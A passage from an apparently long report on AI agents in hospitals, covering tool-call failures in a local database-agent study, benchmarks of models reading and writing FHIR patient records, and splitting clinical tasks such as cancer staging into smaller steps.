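| Evidence | One item | A list, even for one item |

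The model sent a call of the same shape four times. Each time, the server rejected it with an error message that named the three missing fields, but the model did not correct the call.

Other calls never reached the server's checks. The researchers examined 69 final messages from runs that had stopped, and 27 contained a complete tool call written as ordinary text. None of these calls was valid JSON, mostly because of the same extra closing bracket, so a parser that required valid JSON would have missed them all.

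A hospital that saves rejected calls for this kind of analysis also saves the patient numbers and clinical details in them, so it has to protect those records as it would a prompt log.

#### A contradictory refusal

The clearest fault was that two tools had conflicting requirements. `present_answer` required a `presentation` field, which specifies how to display the result (for example, as a table), but `compose_report` did not accept that field. One model with 3 billion parameters omitted the field from `present_answer` and included it in `compose_report`.

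The server rejected the first call because the field was missing. It rejected the second with the instruction "remove presentation", then marked the run as failed because it had no presented answer. The model failed all five data-analysis runs this way but passed every run of the other five tasks.

The calls were saved without their order, so it's impossible to tell from them whether the model deleted the field because of the instruction. But the instruction was wrong regardless of the order, because the field belonged in the other tool's call.

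#### Five changes to the server

Bozoğlan and colleagues changed the server in five ways and left the models, prompts and tasks alone:

1. The server recognises a tool call in ordinary text even if the JSON is broken.
2. If the model puts a database statement in `change`, the server works out the type of change from the statement.
3. If exactly one required field is missing and exactly one unknown field is present, the server treats the unknown field as the missing one. It also accepts a single piece of evidence in place of a list.
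4. In simple calls with two fields, the server corrects a field name that is almost right.
5. If a field belongs to another tool, the error message gives the correct tool and no longer tells the model to remove the field.

The table shows the number of successful runs before and after the changes.

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2, 3 billion parameters | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 7 |
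| Mistral Nemo, 12 billion | 18 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 14 |
| Cogito, 8 billion | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 | 21 |
| GLM-4 | 0 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | 18 of 28 | 24 of 28 | 6 |

The first change did little by itself. In a separate test on four combinations of model and task, it gained one run in one combination, lost one in another and made no difference in the other two. The researchers credit most of the improvement to the changes in how the server reads fields.

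Hospitals should be more cautious about guessing what a field means. Renaming `reason` to `rationale` is harmless in a report about database speed, but if a drug order is missing its dose and the server fills that field with an unrecognised number, an order that would have been rejected could go through with the wrong dose.

#### Why the gains may be too large

The researchers retested models on tasks where they had scored badly. Some low scores are partly bad luck, so the average would tend to rise on a second test even if nothing had changed (*regression to the mean*). This effect is a poor explanation for the two models that rose from zero, but another temporary fault could have caused their first scores.

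For three of the six models, the earlier score also combined runs from different days and settings. The researchers have not repeated all the earlier tests under one configuration, so they can't say how much of the gain came from the changes. They describe the results as field observations.

All the local runs used one laptop, one small database of employees and salaries, and one harness. Some models had only three runs and others had more than 600, because the researchers spent more time on models that were close to passing. The published table gives each model's best session, which favours models with more attempts. Two of its entries, scoring 12 and 0 out of 30, may be the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under different names.

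### How an uncapped context broke a working model

Memory use on the laptop caused failures that looked like model errors. The researchers had not limited the context window, so Ollama reserved memory for the longest text each model could accept. One model with a 7.1 GB file took up 51 GB of the laptop's 64 GB because Ollama reserved memory for 262,144 tokens. The extra 44 GB is about 167 kilobytes per token, which is typical for a model of this size.

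In this state, a model with 3 billion parameters failed all five planning runs. Each run reached the 90-second limit, and the log looked the same as that of a model that couldn't plan. With the context capped at 32,768 tokens, the model used 5.1 GB and passed all five.

The researchers collected the main results before they applied the cap, so they treat the success rates as a lower bound. Models that accept long contexts probably lost the most. Some of the clock losses may have happened because the laptop ran out of memory.

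Ollama's *Context length* page lists a default context length of 256,000 tokens for machines with at least 48 GiB of graphics memory, but only 4,000 for those with less than 24 GiB. Ollama can cut earlier messages from a prompt that doesn't fit, according to its code documentation on pkg.go.dev.

One page of Ollama's documentation recommends a context size of at least 64,000 tokens for agents. Defaults vary between versions, and another page gives a default of 4,096 tokens without mentioning graphics memory. The command `ollama ps` shows how much context and memory a loaded model has. Programs that use OpenAI's request format can't change the context size in a request, so an administrator has to set it on the server.

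### Whether the model or the harness is to blame

Bozoğlan and colleagues argue against asking first whether a model is big enough, because most losses came from models that had started the work. In Soni's ToolFailBench, skipped calls were the most common failure for 18 of 19 models, which seems to show the opposite.

Much of the disagreement comes from the design of the tests. ToolFailBench gives a model one chance to call a tool and counts a call that the system couldn't run as skipped. The database agent returns an error and lets the model try again. A tool call written as ordinary text therefore counts as a skipped tool in ToolFailBench and as a transport loss in the database agent study.

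The number of steps also matters, because a long database task gives a model many chances to use at least one tool before it fails. In the invoice study by Huang and colleagues, the 3-billion-parameter model usually failed because it made no valid call to update the database at the end. Bozoğlan and colleagues would have put many of those runs in the transport class, although the model may have omitted the last step.

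The 75.7% figure is therefore not the share of losses that the harness caused. Of the 69 final messages examined, 42 contained no complete tool call that a better parser could have recovered. Some of the verification losses may have come from reports that were actually inadequate.

The choice of model still made a large difference within the same harness. Five local models, including the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, passed all 30 runs in their best session. Mistral 7B passed 5 and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1 passed 10. Larger models didn't consistently score higher, but some models can work with a demanding harness in which others mostly fail.

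Bozoğlan and colleagues want benchmark publishers to release error messages and parser rules along with the scores, because both can change the result. A hospital can investigate its own failures by changing one part at a time. It can first keep the same harness and swap in a model with a good record on similar tasks. If that model also fails, the harness or serving software is the more likely cause. If it succeeds, the hospital can try the original model on different serving software, with the same prompts and context limit, before deciding that the model is too weak.

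## Agents that work in patient records

Even when the serving software delivers tool calls correctly, an agent still has to find the relevant information in a patient's record, interpret it and place the right orders. On the most realistic test of this work, from May 2026, the best hosted model completed 46% of the tasks and the best open-weight model completed 19%. The largest models now fail mostly because of clinical mistakes, while small models still often fail because of errors in their tool calls.

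### Reading and writing through FHIR

FHIR divides a patient's record into *resources* of fixed types. An Observation holds a laboratory result or a vital sign, a Condition holds a diagnosis, a MedicationRequest holds a prescription, and a ServiceRequest holds an order for a test or a referral. A program reads resources with a GET request and creates them with a POST request. This request looks for a patient's creatinine results since 5 November:

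`GET /fhir/Observation?patient=48213&code=2160-0&date=ge2026-11-05`

The search parameters come after the question mark. The code 2160-0 stands for creatinine in LOINC, an international code list for laboratory tests, and `ge` means "on or after". The server returns a *bundle*, a list of the resources that match every parameter.

To record a blood pressure that a doctor has just measured, the agent sends a new resource, shown here in simplified form:

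`POST /fhir/Observation`

`{"resourceType": "Observation", "status": "final", "code": {"text": "BP"}, "subject": {"reference": "Patient/48213"}, "effectiveDateTime": "2026-12-05T10:15:00Z", "valueString": "118/77 mmHg"}`

The server checks the form of the resource and stores it, but it cannot check whose blood pressure the doctor measured. A wrong patient number can therefore put the reading in someone else's record and still produce a success message. Some harnesses have the model write the whole request and others build it from the arguments of a tool call, but the parameters can be wrong in either case.

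### Empty results that hide a diagnosis

The server returns an empty bundle and no error when nothing matches a search. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) includes a full run that shows this problem. Claude Opus 4.6 was reviewing the record of a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, a lack of the hormone cortisol. It searched her diagnoses by code in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases.

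| Code in the search | What the record contained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| E27.4 | E27.40, adrenal insufficiency | 0 entries |
| E03 | E03.9, underactive thyroid | 0 entries |
| E27.1 (primary adrenal insufficiency) | No such diagnosis | 0 entries |

To a doctor, E27.4 includes E27.40, but this server matched only the exact code. The third search correctly found nothing, but its empty result looked the same as the two misleading ones. The model had already retrieved both diagnoses with a broader search, so the empty results did little harm. But an agent that searched only for E27.4 could have reported that the patient had no adrenal disease.

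Requesting the whole list of diagnoses avoids this error, but the results may be incomplete. The model first requested 20 diagnoses and got 20, but a later request returned 47. A harness can reduce both risks by fetching every page of results and warning the model when a code appears nowhere in the hospital's records.

### MedAgentBench in January 2025

The first widely used test of such agents was *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025). Two doctors wrote 300 short tasks, such as finding a patient's latest magnesium level or ordering potassium if the last result was low. The records contained about 785,000 entries from 100 real Stanford patients, with identifying details removed. The prompt supplied the hospital's own codes, such as "MG" for magnesium, which a model could not have guessed reliably.

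Half the tasks required only reading, and the other half required a write, often after a read. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

| Model | All tasks | Reading only | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (hosted) | 69.67% | 85.33% | 54.00% |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | 64.00% | 72.00% | 56.00% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 685 billion parameters | 62.67% | 70.67% | 54.67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (hosted) | 62.00% | 52.67% | 71.33% |
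| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 51.33% | 38.67% | 64.00% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 46.33% | 50.00% | 42.67% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 19.33% | 38.67% | 0.00% |
| Mistral v0.3, 7 billion | 4.00% | 8.00% | 0.00% |

Nine of the 12 models tested did better at reading patient records than at writing to them, and Jiang and colleagues suggested that hospitals start with agents that only retrieve information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on tasks with more steps, completing every one-step task, 82% of two-step tasks and 23% of longer ones.

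The writing scores measure only whether a model composed the right request. The researchers never sent these requests to the server because restarting it took about 90 seconds. Their program checked each request against hand-written rules and returned a success message to the model.

Many failures were also format errors. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced an invalid action in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped the request in a code block. The grader also rejected "The last HbA1C value is 5.4%" because the answer had to be only the number. These scores therefore understate how often the models found the right information.

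### A rerun with newer models

In *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues tested newer models on the same 300 tasks, using an updated version of the test with structured tool calls. The open-weight GLM 4.7 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.1 and much higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The comparison was probably unfair to GPT-5.1. OpenAI's reasoning models work best when the software running them returns their earlier reasoning along with each tool result, but the software used here did not support this. GPT-5.1 therefore had to continue each task without the reasoning behind its previous tool calls, which may explain part of its lower score.

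GLM 4.7 solved 37 tasks that GPT-5.1 missed. In 25 of them, GPT-5.1 had searched the wrong part of the record or used the wrong category. In another seven, GLM 4.7 placed an order and GPT-5.1 did not. GPT-5.1 failed only one of the 37 because of a badly formatted call, so searching in the right place had become a bigger problem than writing a valid request.

In the rerun, Qwen3 30B-A3B, which fits on a workstation card, also did much better than the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, an encouraging result for small hospitals. The larger model missed 70 tasks that the smaller one solved, and in 51 of them it referred to the patient incorrectly. Repeating one such error across many tasks can make a capable model look weak. Warner and colleagues recommend averaging several runs because 300 tasks is a small sample.

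### PhysicianBench and longer tasks

*PhysicianBench* is much closer to a doctor's work. Liu and colleagues adapted 100 real cases in which a primary care doctor had sent a specialist a written question about a patient. The specialist would read the record and reply with advice. A panel of 11 doctors checked the tasks, which cover 21 specialties and require an average of 27 tool calls.

An agent has 13 tools for searching and writing to the record, and one for saving documents. Unlike in MedAgentBench, the server carries out the writes, and the grader then checks the record for the new order. Each task has several checkpoints, and an agent completes the task only if it passes every one. There are 670 checkpoints across all tasks. The table gives the average completion rate over three runs, the share of tasks completed in all three, and the average number of tool calls per task.

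| Model | Completed, average | Completed in all three runs | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18.0% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18.0% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 9.0% | 22.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | 18.7% | 6.0% | 35.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 17.0% | 5.0% | 42.4 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 16.7% | 6.0% | 29.5 |
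| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.7% | 2.0% | 28.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.7% | 1.0% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3.0% | 30.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.3% | 1.0% | 16.7 |

The gaps between models look larger because a task counts as complete only if every checkpoint passes. Tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average. If checkpoints were equally hard and independent of each other, GPT-5.5 would need to pass about 89% of checkpoints to complete 46.3% of tasks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 78% to complete 18.7%. Still, if an agent leaves out the dose, completing the rest of the task has limited value to the patient.

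Liu and colleagues list MiMo-v2.5-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and MiniMax M2.7 as proprietary. These labels may be wrong, since MiniMax has published the weights of other models, including M2.1, which Warner and colleagues ran on their own server. But all three models scored below DeepSeek V4-Pro, so it would still be the best open-weight model even if the labels were wrong.

Each of the two models listed as open-weight has about a trillion parameters or more, which is too many for most hospitals to run. The test predates GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, so current models would probably score higher.

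#### Where the agents failed

On average across the 12 models, 50.4% of failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning. Another 18.8% tested actions such as placing an order, 18.4% the written note, and 12.4% whether the agent had retrieved the necessary data. Liu and colleagues conclude that clinical reasoning is the main bottleneck. The shares alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a category with more checkpoints will produce more failures even if it is no harder.

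In a closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the failures were rarely outright wrong conclusions. More often, the model's answer was broadly right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. When an action failed, it was usually because the model had described the order in its note but never created it in the record. Even very large models can leave out the last step, a weakness similar to that of the 3-billion-parameter model in the invoice study.

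The adrenal case is one of the rarer wrong conclusions. Every tool call needed to avoid the mistake worked, and the model retrieved a note stating that the patient had *secondary* adrenal insufficiency, which her doctors attributed to steroid eye drops and opioid use. It then diagnosed the *primary* form, a disease of the adrenal glands themselves, because one hormone level was high. It recommended fludrocortisone, which the secondary form doesn't call for. The drug can also raise blood pressure, and the patient already had high blood pressure.

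Liu and colleagues also fault the model for mentioning an urgent cardiology referral without ordering it. In the excerpt of the plan they print, the model recommends the referral only if the patient's blood pressure stays poorly controlled for four to six weeks. Under that plan, the model would have been right not to place the order yet, so whether some actions count as missing may depend on how the grader reads the note.

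### Database queries and smaller models

Programs usually answer questions about many patients by querying a database in SQL, the standard database language, because counting patients through FHIR searches is slow. *EHR-Complex* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on MIMIC-IV, a research database of 365,000 patients and more than 500 million entries from a Boston hospital. An agent had up to 50 turns to run queries or short programs, and its final answer had to match the reference answer exactly.

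The last two columns of the table are averages over six kinds of question, calculated from the published results.

| Model | All questions | About one patient | About groups of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning (hosted) | 65% | 85% | 45% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62% | 85% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 62% | 83% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 (hosted) | 47% | 69% | 25% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 36% | 49% | 23% |
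| Qwen3, 14 billion | 30% | 42% | 18% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 16% | 25% | 7% |

The abstract gives 62.3% as the top score because the researchers used GPT-5.4 only to check the tasks and left it out of the main comparison. Large open-weight models came close to it. The three small Qwen3 models scored far lower, even on questions about a single patient.

Qiao and colleagues categorized 3,814 failures from Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1, mostly with the help of another language model. Kimi K2.5 most often misunderstood the question (38%), and GPT-4.1 most often wrote faulty query logic (41%). The second most common problem for both was finding the right medical code (29% for Kimi K2.5 and 32% for GPT-4.1). For example, MIMIC-IV stores the diabetes code 250.00 as "25000", so a search for the usual form finds nothing.

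Other errors gave believable but wrong numbers. In one case, the agent had to count patients who had a certain bowel diagnosis and a kidney test during their first hospital stay, then a microbiology test during their next one. It used each patient's first stay that met the conditions, even if that was the third or fourth stay overall, and counted 771 patients instead of 250. In another case, the agent looked up the codes for ileus, a blockage of normal bowel movement, but searched only for the newer ICD-10 codes, so it missed everyone whose diagnosis used the older ICD-9 system. The database reported no error in either case.

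#### Queries written in one attempt

The task is even harder when a model can't query the database before answering. *Robust Clinical Querying with Local LLMs* (Blašković, Tanković and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open-weight and two proprietary models on writing SQL for 1,000 questions about an older version of the Boston data. The models received a description of the tables, some sample rows and one example, but they couldn't run their queries and correct them. Each model answered every question three times.

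| Model | Correct results |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (hosted) | 66.1% |
| GPT-5 (hosted) | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 59.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 51.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45.6% |
| BioMistral, 7 billion | 11.8% |

About 86% of the wrong queries contained text that didn't match the database, such as "heart attack" where the record had "myocardial infarction". Only about 7% used the wrong calculation, such as a sum in place of an average. A query could have several errors, so the mismatched text was not always what made the result wrong. Still, an agent should probably search the stored terms before it writes the final query.

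Medical training didn't solve this problem. BioMistral, which was trained on large numbers of medical papers, came last by a wide margin. Blašković and colleagues also cite MedTS, an older system trained for this dataset, which got 78% of queries right, more than any of the nine general-purpose or medical models. Despite the study's title, its open-weight models ran on a hosting company's servers (Fireworks AI), so the results don't include the effects of a hospital's own hardware or settings.

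### Success in repeated runs

A hospital usually runs an agent once per task, so it needs a model that succeeds every time. Over three runs of PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 completed an average of 46.3% of tasks per run, but only 28.0% of tasks in all three. If every task had the same 46.3% chance of success, it would have completed about 10% in all three. The actual figure of 28.0% means that the model solved some tasks reliably and others only occasionally.

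The open-weight models were less dependable across repeated runs. DeepSeek V4-Pro completed 18.7% of tasks in an average run but 6.0% in all three runs, about a third as many. For GPT-5.5, the same ratio was about 60%. A single demonstration could therefore mislead a hospital more about DeepSeek V4-Pro than about GPT-5.5.

Even with the temperature set to zero, an agent's results can vary between runs. In *EHR-Complex*, Qiao and colleagues ran nine models four times on 783 tasks at that setting. The strong models got about 62% of the tasks right in a single run, but fewer than 53% right in all four. Before buying hardware for an agent, a hospital should run each test case several times and count how many the agent gets right every time.

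Repeating a run can also help catch errors in daily use, because if the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because a model can repeat the same error.

### When the tools make a model worse

*MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) points to tool use, rather than medical reasoning, as the main problem. Its 107 tasks are based on medical images and reports, and models get five tools for jobs such as reading text in an image or searching for information. It doesn't use FHIR. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with 31.5 out of 100, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 27.8.

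The researchers then told three models which tool to use at each step but left the arguments and the final answer to the model.

| Model | Model chooses the tools | Researchers choose the tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.3 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.5 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion parameters | 21.6 | 49.5 |

With this help, the 9-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.4. Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the models have clinical reasoning ability but can't use it reliably when they control the tools themselves. Across all 18 models, 58% of the first failures in a run were communication or format errors, and 42% were wrong choices of tool.

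The harness may explain much of the poor performance with tools. GPT-5.4 scored 60.7 when it answered directly from the images without tools, almost twice its score with them. The test also used one style of prompting for every model, and gpt-oss-20b scored only 3.2 and never chose the right tool. That model uses an unusual format for tool calls, so a mismatch with the harness is a more likely explanation than a complete inability to use tools. The small gap between GPT-5.4 and Qwen3 8B may therefore reflect difficulty with the same software more than equal ability.

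### Tool use or clinical reasoning

Tool use is still the first limit for models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters, because their clinical reasoning hardly matters if they can't get the data. Mistral 7B failed every MedAgentBench task that required writing to the patient record, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered only a quarter of the single-patient questions in *EHR-Complex*.

Models with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters have both problems. Qwen3.5 9B more than doubled its MedCTA score when the tools were chosen for it, but it still failed on about half the work. Training can also narrow the gap. Qiao and colleagues raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3's score from 36% to 55% by fine-tuning it on successful runs by Kimi K2.5. The test used the same database and the same kinds of question as the training, so the model probably learned more about working with that database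 than about medicine.

For the largest models, the evidence suggests that failures come from clinical reasoning, although searching and reasoning are hard to separate. GPT-5.5 searched more than Claude Opus 4.6 and was more faithful to the record. In one task, Claude wrote that a patient was not taking a proton pump inhibitor, a type of stomach-acid drug, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. A grader could count this as poor reasoning or as a failure to use the data. More searching isn't enough by itself, since Kimi K2.6 made as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 but completed little more than a third as many tasks.

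Liu and colleagues tested no model small enough for a workstation, so PhysicianBench can't show which limit such a model would reach first on long tasks. A hospital can find out by taking a sample of its own failed tasks, putting the relevant parts of each record directly into the prompt, and running the model again without tools. If the answers are now right, the hospital should improve the searches and the harness. If they are still wrong, the task needs a stronger model or a doctor.

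## Splitting a task into smaller steps

A hospital that can't run a larger model can give its existing model smaller tasks. *Decomposition* replaces one large request with several smaller ones and joins the answers with ordinary code. Scores were higher with decomposition in most of the clinical studies that compared it with a single request. But the researchers usually also improved the prompts, added checks or took repeated votes, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from splitting.

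### One staging task asked two ways

Suppose a CT report describes a 4.2 cm lung tumour that has grown into the superior vena cava, a large vein leading to the heart, with no metastases outside the chest. Doctors grade the tumour itself from T1 to T4. Under the criteria in *Augmenting Large Language Model With Prompt Engineering and Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a tumour of this size is normally T2b, but growth into a great vessel makes it T4.

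A model given the report and staging criteria in a single prompt must find the tumor's diameter, identify the vein invasion, apply the rule that invasion takes precedence over size, and return the correct stage code. If it incorrectly answers "T2b", the answer alone doesn't show whether it missed the invasion or misapplied the rule.

The split version asks three questions and leaves the rules to a program:

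| Question | Answer | Rule in the program |
|---|---|---|
| How many centimetres across is the tumour? | 4.2 | Over 3 and up to 5 cm is T2, over 5 and up to 7 is T3, over 7 is T4 |
| Has it grown into a great vessel? | Yes | T4 |
| How many metastases are there outside the chest? | 0 | None is M0, one is M1b, more is M1c |

The program takes the highest T code and returns T4, M0. A real plan would also need questions about lymph nodes, other structures the tumour could invade, and spread within the chest.

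When the final stage is wrong, staff can see which answer caused it. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on GPT-3 in *Decomposed Prompting* and compared the steps to functions in a software library. An engineer can test one step alone, rewrite its prompt or replace it with ordinary code. Adding a step that only repaired the format of the answers raised scores on two sets of maths problems by 14 to 17 points.

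Short prompts also give the model fewer rules to follow at once. *BIT.UA-AAUBS at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) used models to rewrite patients' questions as clinical questions of at most 15 words. With more rules in the prompt, the models sometimes ignored them or left out key terms.

### How errors multiply

If all *n* steps must be right, each is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, then:

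chance that the whole task is right = p^n

Twenty steps that are each 98% accurate give 0.98^20, or about 67%.

| Accuracy of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A single prompt also has this problem, because the model still has to get the same facts right within one answer. Splitting helps if p^n is higher than the accuracy of the single prompt. If the single prompt is right 57% of the time, five steps must each be more than 89% accurate to beat it, and twenty steps more than 97%.

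Splitting a task into smaller questions helps when each question is much easier than the original task. It can also help when staff or software can check each answer separately. For example, in a chain of twenty steps, each 98% accurate, correcting half the errors at each step raises the accuracy per step to 99% and the chance of getting all twenty steps right from 67% to 82%.

The formula underestimates accuracy when some errors don't affect the result. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on 100 lung cancer reports. It was right on 92% of T codes, 86% of N codes (lymph nodes) and 92% of M codes (distant spread). Multiplying these gives 73%, but the model got the overall clinical stage right in 90% of cases. Many combinations of codes lead to the same stage, and distant spread means stage IV whatever the other two codes are. Errors may also cluster in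 the same confusing reports.

### Direct comparisons with a single prompt

Spaanderman and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing six ways of prompting in their study of 15 open-weight models. For one of these, they drew up a chart of small questions by hand, in which earlier answers determined the next question. The whole conversation stayed in the model's context, so the model still had access to its earlier answers at each step.

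Splitting the task into separate questions ranked first in 37 of 105 combinations of model and report set. A prompt with three worked examples ranked first in 28, and a plain instruction in 6. The average gain of 12.7% over a plain instruction appears to cover only the combinations in which splitting ranked first, so a hospital that split every task might gain less.

Splitting can also make results worse. In *Entity Decomposition with Filtering*, Averly and Ning (2024) used 7-billion-parameter models trained to find named items in text, and replaced a search for "treatments" with separate searches for medications, procedures, devices and so on. One model's F1 score fell from 0.54 to 0.44 on one set of clinical notes.

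The narrower categories included some items that didn't belong in the original one. An endoscopy, for example, is a medical procedure but may be used only for diagnosis. When Averly and Ning added a step that asked whether each item was a treatment, F1 rose to 0.60. But for medical tests in the same notes, F1 stayed below the original score even with the extra step.

### A hosted planner and a local reader

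Someone has to design the smaller steps, and a hosted model can do this without seeing any patient text. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MedOrchestra*, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan the staging of pancreatic cancer and a local Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters to read the reports. The system works as follows:

1. The hosted model receives a description of the task, a clinical guideline and preferences such as the output format. It writes the subtasks, a prompt for each, rules for combining the answers, and invented test cases with the expected answers.
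2. The local model answers the test cases. The hosted model examines the mistakes and rewrites each prompt until the local model gets at least 80% of its cases right.
3. Staff copy the finished prompts to a hospital server with no network connection. The local model applies them to each patient's report, with questions on matters such as involvement of blood vessels and distant spread.
4. The rules turn the answers into one of four stages: resectable (a surgeon can remove the tumour), borderline resectable, locally advanced or metastatic. The system repeats the process five times and takes the most common stage.

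A pass mark of 80% is low for a chain of steps. If each of five steps were right 80% of the time and errors were independent, all five would be right for only about a third of reports.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 100 CT and MRI reports from a South Korean hospital, written in a mixture of Korean and English. Half were free text and half followed a structured form. The researchers removed each report's conclusion and used it to determine the correct stage. They left out five reports whose stage was unclear. Three specialists staged the same reports.

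| Who staged the reports | Free text (47 reports) | Structured (48 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, single prompt | 48.9% | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3, single prompt with the full guideline | 56.6% | 77.1% |
| MedOrchestra | 70.2% | 85.4% |
| Surgeon | 66.0% | 81.3% |
| Gastroenterologist | 59.6% | 81.3% |
| Radiologist | 55.3% | 79.2% |

This direct comparison with a single prompt doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the task, because MedOrchestra also had prompts that a stronger model had tested and revised, rules written in code, and five votes per report. Lee and colleagues don't mention using votes with the single prompts. They also didn't test a plan written by a doctor, so the results don't show whether the hosted planner was necessary.

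The evidence that MedOrchestra stages cancer better than specialists is weak. MedOrchestra staged two more reports correctly than the surgeon in each format. The specialists could answer "indeterminate", which apparently counted as an error. About 20% to 30% of the free-text reports lacked enough detail outside the conclusion, so neither the system nor the specialists could have staged all of them reliably.

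Splitting a task into smaller steps shows which question is hard without making it easier to answer. MedOrchestra's most worrying errors came from uncertain wording. It tended to treat findings described as "likely" or "suspicious for" as definite and so assigned too advanced a stage, which could lead a doctor to rule out surgery for a patient who might benefit from it. *LLM-powered prostate cancer staging from PSMA-PET/CT reports using PROMISE v2* reports a similar problem in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model did well on lymph nodes and metastases, which reports often state plainly, but struggled with hedged descriptions of how far the tumour had grown.

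#### What the hosted model learns

Lee and colleagues' privacy claim holds for the process they describe. The hosted model received only the task, the guideline, invented cases and the local model's answers to those cases, so this step did not need the contracts that patient text requires. The protection depends on staff keeping real reports out of the revision process. An engineer who pastes in a failed report to get a better prompt would send patient text to the company hosting the model.

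A request to a hosted model also shows what the hospital is trying to do. That reveals little in routine cancer staging, but *Ask Without Telling* (2026) gives the example of a public health authority using a hosted model to help allocate something among hospitals. Removing sensitive values from the request would still leave the plan visible. The paper proposes sending a substitute problem with the same structure.

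The risk is greater if the local model asks for help with individual patients. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrivMeSA* that details such as age or a rare diagnosis can accumulate over several consultations until they identify a patient. Their system trains a local agent to balance accuracy against this risk, which it measures over everything sent during a visit. The agent also stores general lessons from past consultations so it can handle later cases without asking again.

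*PrivScope* (2026) studies a similar problem in a system that searches for medical providers. The local program may hold a patient's exact address, calendar and insurance details, and can easily include them in a request that doesn't need them. MedOrchestra avoids these problems because it plans once per task, before it processes any patient's report.

### Pipelines for symptoms, strokes and mammograms

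*Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Bai, Cui and Finkelstein, 2026) compares single prompts with a two-step process. The first step lists the symptoms a note explicitly mentions, and the second assigns diagnostic codes to them. A program then deletes lines containing words such as "possible" or "implied", which often signal a guess. The researchers developed the prompts on 93 public sample notes with Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters).

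| Method | F1, symptoms | F1, codes |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt, instruction only | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Single prompt with code definitions | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Single prompt that also forbids assumptions | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Two steps | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Two steps and the deletion program | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The jump from 0.69 to 0.86 is large, but the researchers made other changes at the same time. They added definitions of "symptom" and "sign" and told the model to ignore numerical examination results, which it had been mistaking for symptoms. They also measured the gain on the notes they had used to improve the prompts.

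Bai and colleagues tested only the final pipeline on 500 new notes, using Llama and gpt-oss-120b. Llama's average score per note for symptoms was 0.95, and gpt-oss-120b's was 0.97. But 431 of the notes contained no relevant symptom, and a model got full marks on those for returning nothing. When the researchers pooled the symptoms across all notes, Llama scored 0.73 and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.88.

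Llama's main weakness was inventing symptoms. More than a third of those it reported were wrong, compared with 11% for gpt-oss-120b using the same steps. gpt-oss-120b also generated text more than five times as fast on the same workstation. Replacing the model therefore improved the results considerably, even after the researchers had split the task.

The stroke pipeline in *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) splits only the checking into steps. The researchers used a fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to extract all the required facts from Korean neurology notes with one prompt, then applied several checks to the records of 1,166 patients.

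| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single prompt with three examples | 64.9% |
| After rules, such as a permitted range for the stroke severity score | 74.8% |
| After a comparison of each value with the note | 86.0% |
| After doctors reviewed selected records | 97.0% |

The study compared each stage with a single prompt, but it did not test asking for each fact separately from the start. The third stage comes close. For each extracted value, the software found the three most relevant passages in the note and asked the model to confirm or correct the value using only those passages. This raised accuracy by 11 points.

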